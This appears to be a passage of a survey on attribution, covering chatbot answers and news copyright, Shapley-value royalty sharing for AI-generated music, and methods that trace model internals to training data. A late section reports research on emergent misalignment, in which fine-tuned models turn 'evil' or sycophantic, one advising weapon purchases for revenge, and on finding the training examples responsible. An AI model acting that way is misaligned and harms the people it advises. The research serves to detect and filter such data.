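One could score well on this test by naming the suggestion as the source whenever the answer agrees with it, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. That strategy is useless among answers that all agree with the suggestion, but CREDIT still raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 0.49 to 0.77. CREDIT also raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages written to argue for wrong answers to science questions. It barely helped with information in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

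### An article that was both retrieved and learned

If the dolphin article was in Gemini's training data and the chatbot also retrieved it, either the training or the retrieved text may be enough on its own for the model to describe the singer's plan.

| Article in the training data | Article in the prompt | Does the answer describe the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
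| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

Deleting the article from the prompt leaves the answer unchanged, and so does retraining the model without the article while keeping it in the prompt. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that the article had no influence, although the model couldn't have given the answer if the article had been missing from both the prompt and the training data. The same thing happens with the lender that accepts either a clean record or a sufficient income.

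ContextCite can't detect that a model used a retrieved article if the model could also have produced the answer from training. It found the two redundant articles in the earlier example by deleting both, but it can't delete what the model learned in training. The answer stays likely whichever sentences remain, so every score is close to zero. CREDIT would train the model to output "none", because removing the article wouldn't change the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* acknowledges that "non-influential" doesn't rule out the model relying on the information internally.

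Answers often stay the same even in ordinary tests. *SELD* (2026) reports that in 63% to 78% of cases, the answer did not change whether a key sentence or a control sentence was missing.

The joint test is to retrain the model without the article, ask the question with the article deleted from the prompt, and compare the answer with those in the other three rows. This requires removing every copy of the article and other sites' reports of the story. If the plan disappears from the answer only when the article is missing from both training and the prompt, the article was necessary, but having it in either place was enough. If the answer still describes the plan, the model had another source.

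Even the joint test doesn't show whether the original answer came from the retrieved article or from training. The model may have taken everything from the article and relied on its training only once the article was removed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models disregard an answer they learned in training in over 60% of cases when the prompt contains other text, even irrelevant text.

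Changing a fact in the retrieved passages gives better evidence of whether the model used them. Of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. A model can therefore know a fact and still answer from the passages. However, the altered passages contradict the model's memory, which the original passages didn't, and the model may behave differently when the two agree.

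Abbas and colleagues also looked for a signal that identifies claims from memory without altering the passages. They measured how often each signal ranks a claim from memory above one from the passages, where chance is 50%. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 51%. The best signals, which compare the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, scored about 78%. But among claims the model had already learned in training, one of these fell to 65%, because it mostly detects what the model has learned. Methods that read the model's internal values might do better, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test any.

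### Who can run these tests

Google could delete an article from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, provided it has kept the version of the model that gave the answer. A publisher can't edit Gemini's prompt, but it could put up a test page on its own website, change an unimportant detail and see whether the chatbot's answer changes too. This would show whether the chatbot reads the page now, which is weak evidence about an answer from 2023.

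Only the developer can do the other half of the joint test, because it requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. A model trained before the article appeared is an easier substitute, though it will differ in many other ways. Retraining is unnecessary if the article came out after the model's training ended, as often happens with breaking news, because the weights can't contain the article. Deleting it from the prompt is then enough.

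Researchers can get the same effect by inventing the facts. *MemoReason* (2026) compares answers about factual documents with answers about fictitious versions. On questions that only required finding the answer in the document, all nine models did worse when the fictitious version had a different answer, six of them significantly. This suggests that memory helps even when the document contains the answer.

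In the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026), the council's director, Angela Mills Wade, says that publishers lack the information to establish whether and how AI services have used their journalism, and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that no use took place. Her objection applies to Szpunar's conclusion about training, because Google holds the records that could confirm or refute it. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in March 2026, Google's lawyer conceded that the reproduction of existing text can't be completely ruled out with such systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

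A log of the pages the chatbot fetched would be more useful than the joint test for assessing the infringement that Szpunar considers relevant. It would show whether the system had copied the article and could help show whether it had bypassed a paywall. A court could then compare the two texts to decide whether the article's expression was recognisable in the answer, even if the model had also learned the story in training.

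## Dividing royalties among musicians by influence on the output

In September 2025, Stim, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, launched a licence for AI companies that want to train on its members' music. The first company to take the licence was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs. According to Desmarais (2025), Songfox will use Sureel's technology to trace each generated song back to the human works behind it, so that the artists get some of the revenue.

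Infringement requires a copy, but a licence can also pay for influence that leaves no copy, such as a ballad's part in teaching a model how to build up to a chorus. Stim argues that training data keeps producing value whenever someone uses an AI service or streams its output, and that rights holders deserve payment in proportion to what their works contributed. Dividing royalties this way requires a number for each work's contribution, which training-data attribution could supply.

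Stim also argues that copyright already covers this influence. The Munich court considered learning general patterns to be permitted analysis, which suggests that copyright does not cover the influence, but a company that has signed the licence owes the money either way.

### What Stim pays for

Stim divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money from generated music by attribution where attribution is reliable, and otherwise by analogy with how the AI service used each work in training. Stim's *License for AI services* requires the company running the service to use an attribution provider Stim has approved and to report which works influenced its output and how much. The company needs a new licence if it retrains the model.

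CISAC's launch announcement, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, describes the revenues as auditable in real time. But Stim itself calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and wants monthly reports from licensees at first so that it can evaluate the technology.

Stim limited the first version of its AI licence to works whose owners it had asked individually, beginning with recordings from rights holders in Cora Music. In June 2026 it added AI to the rights it manages for all its members, but songwriters still have to approve each work, according to Stim (2026). Stim's *Annual report 2025* gives total payouts of 2,658 million kronor but no separate amount for the AI licence. Stim doesn't appear to have published any results from the monthly reports, so it is unclear whether attribution has determined anyone's pay yet.

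Other organisations are also still experimenting. Music Business Worldwide's *Canada's SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner* reports that the Canadian society SOCAN approved a different provider, Musical AI, in July 2026 and is exploring how to apply its technology. Music Week's *IMPEL and IMPF collaborate on sandbox project with Sureel AI* describes a closed trial in which independent publishers will test what Sureel's technology can and can't do.

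### Sharing revenue by Shapley values

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose a way to calculate the shares. For a generated song x and a set S of copyright owners, they define the value of the owners' data as

v(S) = ln( p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ).

Here p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on public-domain data and the works of the owners in S would generate x, and p_∅(x) is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain data. A value of 10 means the owners' works make x about 22,000 times as likely. Each owner's Shapley value is the average amount their works add to this value, over every order in which the owners could join. An owner's share of the money is their Shapley value divided by the total, with negative values counted as zero.

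Suppose songs A and B are duplicates with different owners. Having either or both adds 6 to the value, and a different song, C, adds 4, so the total is 10.

Leave-one-out retraining gives A and B scores of 0, because removing either leaves the other in place, and gives C a score of 4. If these scores determined the shares, C's owner would get all the money, although the music in A and B accounts for 6 of the 10. Shapley values average what each adds over all the orders in which A, B and C could join the training set. A and B get 3 each, because whichever joins first adds 6 and the other adds nothing, and C gets 4, because it adds 4 in every order.

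The developer also wants a share. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as another player, without whom nobody's data has any value. In this example, the developer would get 2 of the 4 from C, because neither produces any value without the other. It would get 4 of the 6 from A and B, because the two songs can replace each other but not the developer. Its total would be 6 of the 10. The more interchangeable the songs are, the more the developer keeps. Musicians might reasonably reject this way of setting the overall split, even if they accept Shapley values for dividing the rest.

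### Uploading copies

If each file counts as a separate player, A's owner can earn more by uploading the song again.

| Copies of A | A's owner | B's owner | C's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

All the copies of A and B split the 6 equally, so A's owner gains only at the expense of B's. C's owner would gain nothing by copying C, since C shares its 4 with no other song. The table assumes that extra copies don't change what the model learns. In practice, repetition can make a model more likely to reproduce a song, which could also increase the total credited to A.

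Wang and colleagues acknowledge that owners can manipulate the shares by uploading copies. The simplest remedy is to treat each owner's whole catalogue as one player, which restores the split of 3, 3 and 4 however many copies A's owner uploads. An owner could get around this by registering under several names, so the society would also have to check identities.

Another remedy is to remove duplicates before training. Stim's reports must include identifiers such as the ISWC, a code for a composition, which would help to match several recordings of one work. Disguised copies, such as a version with a different tempo and title, are harder to catch. Even perfect matching wouldn't show which owner is entitled to the money, which only ownership records can establish. If B is a pirated copy of A, B's owner should get nothing, but the two songs get the same score because they have the same effect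 on the model.

Switching to the Banzhaf value helps less than it seems to, because uploading a copy can still raise an owner's share of a fixed pot. The Banzhaf value averages what a song adds over all possible sets of the other songs, with equal weight for each set. It also gives 3, 3 and 4 in the original example. If A's owner uploads a second copy, each of the three duplicates adds 6 only when the other two are absent, which is true of a quarter of the sets. Each duplicate is therefore valued at 1.5, and the total for A's owner is still 3. But the values now add up to 8.5 instead of 10, so if the pot is divided in proportion to them, A's owner gets 35% instead of 30%. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on resistance to copying dealt with the values and not with shares of their total.

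Owners who can influence the scoring have other ways to cheat, so someone independent should oversee it. Sureel's founder describes its role as neutral, but Music Business Worldwide's *WMG's Sureel teams up with Symphonic* reports that Warner Music Group bought the company in June 2026. A record company therefore owns a tool that could help decide how much its competitors earn. This makes an outside audit more important, though it isn't evidence of bias.

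### Reducing the cost

Exact Shapley values require a separately trained model for every combination of owners, so Wang and colleagues think their method works best when a few large owners hold the data. They also suggest calculating shares for a random sample of sales and applying each owner's average share to all the revenue, which gives the right totals on average if prices are unrelated to the shares. In-Run Data Shapley, a method they cite, avoids this repetition by calculating values during a single training run.

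Wang and colleagues tested the exact calculation with four painters, fine-tuning an image model on different combinations of their works. The painter whose style an image imitated got the largest share. In a similar test with four brands' logos, they asked for logos of other companies, such as Coca-Cola, and the shares came out nearly equal. They count this as a success because no owner got a disproportionate share. But dividing by the total hides how small the contributions are. Four owners with Shapley values of 0.01 would still each get a quarter of the owners' money, so a payment rule should probably also reduce the total paid to owners when the total value is low.

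*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses influence functions, which need only one trained model, to estimate each training song's leave-one-out effect on a generated song. It proposes multiplying these scores by how often people play or license the output. Because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its notes, a training song's influence on the passage is the sum of its influences on those notes. If a film uses only eight bars, the platform can add up the scores for those bars.

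Deng and colleagues tested the estimates by removing random groups of songs from the training data and retraining two models that generate notes rather than sound. The better of two methods gave estimates whose rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 for piano music and 0.41 for pop songs. However, royalties based on leave-one-out scores would pay nothing for duplicates, even if the scores were perfect.

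The scores also don't determine how to convert influence into payments. In a simulation with 28,000 training songs and 500 generated ones, Deng and colleagues first paid only the most influential song for each output, and the top 1% of training songs received 60% of the royalties. When they divided each payment equally among the 500 most influential songs, the top 1% received 2.6%.

### How much error a payment rule can bear

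Royalties depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether the sizes are accurate enough. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an open music generator, on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times with one catalogue left out each time. They treated the resulting changes in the model's loss on 200 generated recordings as the true contributions a, and compared them with attribution scores â from two methods. Their measure of accuracy is

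I = Cov(â, a) / Var(â).

If I is 0.3 and a catalogue's score is 10 points above its average, the best linear guess is that its true contribution is 3 points above average.

In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a musician receives a fixed fee plus a royalty equal to a rate ρ times the musician's score times the revenue. Noisy scores make royalties unpredictable, so the framework sets ρ to I/α, limited to between 0 and 1, where I measures how reliable the scores are (1 if perfect) and α measures how much the musician dislikes risk. With α = 2, perfect scores would justify a rate of 0.5. The typical catalogue had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05, which makes I about 0.05 and ρ about 0.02, so nearly all the payment should be a fixed fee.

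At that level of risk aversion, none of the 22 catalogues had scores accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. One catalogue of classical music did when α was 1 or less, but only with one of the methods. The signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times as high to close half of the welfare gap between current and perfect attribution. Fixed fees also did better in a second test, on melodies and harmonies by 100 artists.

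The two methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. If that factor were the same for every catalogue, it would cancel out when the platform divided a fixed royalty pool. But for 6 of the 22 catalogues, one method's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose, an error that wouldn't cancel out.

These results may make attribution look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without each catalogue, so some of the apparent error could come from chance differences between training runs. A monthly payment would also cover far more than 200 outputs, and averaging over more outputs reduces random errors. But a method that consistently underrates a catalogue will still underpay it every month.

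The rule I/α assumes that linking pay to contribution is valuable in itself. Zhang and colleagues show that a platform interested only in profit would choose a fixed fee even with perfect influence scores, because it would have to compensate musicians for the risk of taking royalties.

The law firm Venable (2026) notes that markets already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules, so attribution only has to be reliable enough for people to take part. That is a fair standard, but the methods in these tests don't meet it for most catalogues. Sureel's method might do better, which is a reason to test it against retraining before anyone's income depends on it.

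### Paying without influence scores

Flat fees give musicians a predictable income and need no attribution, but they don't grow with the AI company's revenue. A uniform fee also underpays musicians with distinctive styles. Zhang and colleagues argue that these musicians are likely to leave first and are the hardest to replace. Negotiating a separate fee for each catalogue would reduce this problem but would require more bargaining.

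Streaming services usually pay by usage. Spotify, for example, divides revenue among rights holders according to their share of streams. But someone who plays a generated song isn't streaming any of the training songs, so a collecting society would have to use a proxy, such as how often each training song is streamed on its own. This would be simple to calculate and audit, but a hit would earn more than an obscure song even if the model had learned more from the obscure one.

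Payment by similarity resembles YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and directs revenue to its owners. Outsiders can compare a generated song with a catalogue without access to the model, and musicians can hear the resemblance. Deng and colleagues found that similarity and influence scores agreed on the few most influential songs, so similarity may work well for near-copies. But over the whole training set, three automatic measures of similarity had rank correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the effects of retraining. When Deng and colleagues removed songs that had high influence scores but didn't sound like the output, the retrained model became less likely to generate that output. Payment by similarity would give the writers of those songs little or nothing.

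Fixed fees negotiated for each catalogue look like the best choice until attribution improves. Stim's equal division of the training money is simpler and avoids measurement error, but it pays the same for a song that added something new to the model as for one that could be left out without any effect. A royalty could be added for catalogues whose attribution scores have matched the results of retraining.

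## Methods that join two of the questions

Shapley values can divide responsibility for a loan refusal between two facts about an applicant, and can also divide a royalty pool between songwriters. In their 2025 position paper on unified attribution, Zhang and colleagues argue that such overlaps exist because attribution to inputs, training data and components is a single subject that three research communities have developed separately. They say the methods differ mainly in which part of the system they examine.

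### The same techniques three times

Their main evidence is a table of nearly 50 methods sorted by technique. The version below keeps one method per cell.

| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one part | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient similarity | Attribution patching |
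| Gradients and curvature | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None listed |
| Following a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and measures the change in the output. Data Shapley treats training examples as the players in a cooperative game, and Neuron Shapley does the same with neurons.

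Shah and colleagues introduced COAR in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). It works on any model that can be divided into components, from random forests to deep neural networks. COAR ablates many different sets of components, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which components remain. Each component's coefficient is its attribution score, so the predicted effect of removing a set is the sum of its members' scores. LIME uses a similar method for input features, and datamodels use one for training examples.

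The best argument for a single theory is probably that the three kinds of attribution share techniques and therefore share problems. All three take a lot of computation on large models, can give results that change with the random seed, and lack an agreed test of accuracy. The small network supports this view, since redundancy made the results of one-at-a-time removal misleading whatever the parts were, and all the gradient scores came from one Taylor expansion.

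A remedy that works for one kind of attribution may work for another. Averaging is one example. SmoothGrad averages input attributions over noisy copies of the input, TRAK averages over several retrained models, and causal tracing averages over several draws of noise. Zhang and colleagues also suggest applying techniques to kinds of attribution where they haven't yet been used, such as using curvature to score components.

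### One output, three linear formulas

However, answers aren't interchangeable just because they come from the same technique. For example, we can fit a linear formula to the small network's output of 4 for the input (1, 1) in each of the three ways in the table's last row. Each part is coded as 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the fit weights all combinations equally.

| Parts removed | What the fit requires | Best-fitting formula |
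|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 runs of the trained network | 0.75 + 2.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 |
| Hidden units | 4 runs of the trained network | 3·h1 + 1·h2 |
| Training examples | 8 training runs | 1.5 + 0.25·A + 1.25·B + 1.75·C |

All three formulas correctly fit the same output. But the scores for A, B and C describe networks with other weights, so they don't predict what would happen if h1 failed in this one. The score of 3 for h1 also doesn't predict the result of training without A.

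Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make a similar point about training data alone. Removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

Zhang and colleagues call the three kinds of attribution complementary. They mention that input attribution may show no reliance on sensitive facts while some of the model's neurons encode biased patterns. Their theory explains well how the methods calculate attributions and where the calculations go wrong. It doesn't settle which method a refused applicant or a songwriter needs, because that depends on which change is imagined and what stays fixed.

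Zhang and colleagues also discuss the view that the three fields should keep developing separately, since each can draw on different related work. Researchers can compare training-data attribution with other ways of choosing data, for instance, and component attribution with methods for pruning networks. They concede another objection, that the three techniques leave out some methods, such as those based on sparse autoencoders.

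Zhang and colleagues think their position fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's observation that different communities mean different things by attribution, partly for historical and cultural reasons. The observation also seems a reason for caution, because a common vocabulary could hide these differences unless everyone states the counterfactual.

### Changing the quantity explained

Zhang and colleagues want more research on how the parts of a system interact, such as how patterns in the training data end up in neurons. One way to study this is to keep the influence function but apply it to something inside the model. For any quantity q that depends smoothly on the weights, the influence of a training text z is

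I(z) = −∇qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where a positive score predicts that giving z more weight would raise q. Researchers usually take q from the loss on an answer, but the derivation doesn't require that.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) was an early attempt to trace a concept inside a network to training examples. It used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer, to measure how well the network had learned the concept.

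### Which texts build an induction head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training texts produce an induction head. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and an induction head is one that continues patterns from earlier in the text, such as completing "Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier "Aunt Sally". Their method has four steps:

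1. Find the head, by measuring how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one.
2. Define q as the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token, in random sequences that repeat.
3. Compute each training text's influence on q, using only the gradients and curvature of the head's own weights.
4. Delete or duplicate the highest-scoring texts and train again.

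They applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and analyzed only the period of training in which the head forms. For the smallest model, that period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered about a million texts, and they selected the top 100,000.

Deleting the selected texts delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it develop faster. Deleting or duplicating random texts had little effect. The runs kept the original random seeds and, apart from the intervention, the original order of the data, so chance is less of a concern than in Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison.

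Many of the selected texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To check whether the method had found more than repetition, Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the selected texts in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other properties. Duplicating the selected texts still had a larger effect than duplicating the control set.

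But the selected texts mainly affected how fast the head formed, rather than whether it formed. Models trained with extra copies of these texts and models trained without them eventually reached similar scores. The head also kept developing when the researchers masked the gradients of 95% of the texts in part of this period.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 texts for the smallest model, then write programs that generate new texts with those patterns. Adding such texts raised the head's score by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns from that model's own top texts.

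They also computed scores for models with up to 7 billion parameters, which took 384 GPU-hours for the largest. They didn't retrain these models, so the texts they found for them are only plausible candidates.

Many researchers believe that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50. Deleting the selected texts weakened in-context learning and duplicating them strengthened it, and the head's score changed in the same direction each time. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads and in-context learning are linked, but acknowledge possible confounders.

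Repetitive text could also teach other parts of the model to use context, so the experiment shows that the texts affect both the induction head and in-context learning, but not that one causes the other. Separate evidence for a causal link comes from Crosbie and Shutova, who found, according to Chen and colleagues, that ablating induction heads makes models worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

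### Which examples strengthen a concept

*Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, takes q to be the strength of a concept in the model's activations, because ordinary influence scores depend too much on the wording of the answer being explained. For example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary scores pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while scores for the concept "evil" pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

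The method works as follows:

1. Find a direction v that represents a trait in the activations of one layer.
2. Collect the fine-tuned model's own answers and select those that show the trait most strongly.
3. Define q as v · a, where a is the activation at that layer for the selected answers.
4. Compute each training example's influence on q with EK-FAC.

Kowal and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The four training sets contained opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics, and half the answers in each were bad. They ranked the examples, then retrained the models either without the highest-ranked ones or on those alone. Training Qwen on the whole code dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training it on only the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high.

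They report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and for both traits they studied, evil and sycophancy. They also derived two faster methods by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and making further simplifications. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to invert the Hessian.

| Method | What it compares | Seconds |
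|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients of the loss on the answer and on the training example | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradients of the concept's strength and of the loss on the training example | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | The concept's strength in the training answer and in the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 |
| Vector filter | The training answer's activations and the concept's direction | 57 |

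The vector filter measures how strongly an example already activates the concept before fine-tuning, and no longer estimates a counterfactual. It therefore works when bad examples visibly express the concept. On the mathematics dataset it sometimes failed completely, presumably because incorrect arithmetic doesn't express evil.

The vector filter did best on a more realistic dataset, though. When Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, the model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8, so a developer who only wants cleaner data may not need an influence function.

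The retraining tests rated the models' answers but did not measure the strength of the concept inside the retrained models. They are good evidence that the selected examples affected the behaviour, but they don't establish that the examples did so by strengthening the concept.

### When a chain of attributions holds

Both methods lead naturally to claims of the form "these texts strengthened this unit, and the unit changed the output". Each part of such a claim needs its own intervention. Researchers can test the first part by retraining the model without the texts and measuring the unit, and the second by changing the unit in the trained model and measuring the output.

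A high influence score does not replace the first test. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic answers to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Scoring single tokens worked much better, and penalising about 2% of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

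Even if both links pass their tests, combining them may give a false statement about the output. In the small network, leaving out A raises h1's contribution by 1 but doesn't change the output, because h2's contribution falls by the same amount. A chain through h1 would also miss C's effect, since leaving out C lowers the output by 1 without changing h1's contribution.

Mechanistic data attribution is vulnerable to this mistake because it is limited to the weights of one unit. If we retrain θ1 without A but hold θ2 at 1, θ1 settles at 3.5 and the output at 4.5. Full retraining without A gives 4 for both θ1 and the output.

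Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out the effects texts can have on a head through earlier heads that feed into it. They also saw signs of compensation in the model with 160 million parameters, where the interventions weakened some heads while strengthening others.

Links may also fail to combine because an effect is too small. In the simplified example of the misaligned model, a harmful answer required v · x above 1. Texts that raise it from 0.2 to 0.8 strengthen the persona, and the persona causes harmful answers, but these texts alone would cause none. The two links may also hold for different prompts. Insecure code might strengthen a persona only inside code templates, while a steering experiment tests the persona on ordinary questions.

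A claim about the output therefore needs a third experiment, in which one retrains the model without the texts and measures the output directly. Copying the unit's value from the retrained model into the original then measures how much of the effect went through the unit. For A in the small network, the effect through h1 is +1, and the effect through h2 cancels it. In a large model, this test makes sense only if the unit has the same role in both models, which is doubtful if they started from different random weights.

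Matlin and colleagues likewise require a separately validated account that links data, representations and behaviour. They add that even such an account wouldn't identify the best data for future training, because texts that helped a model learn something may be of little use once the model has learned it.
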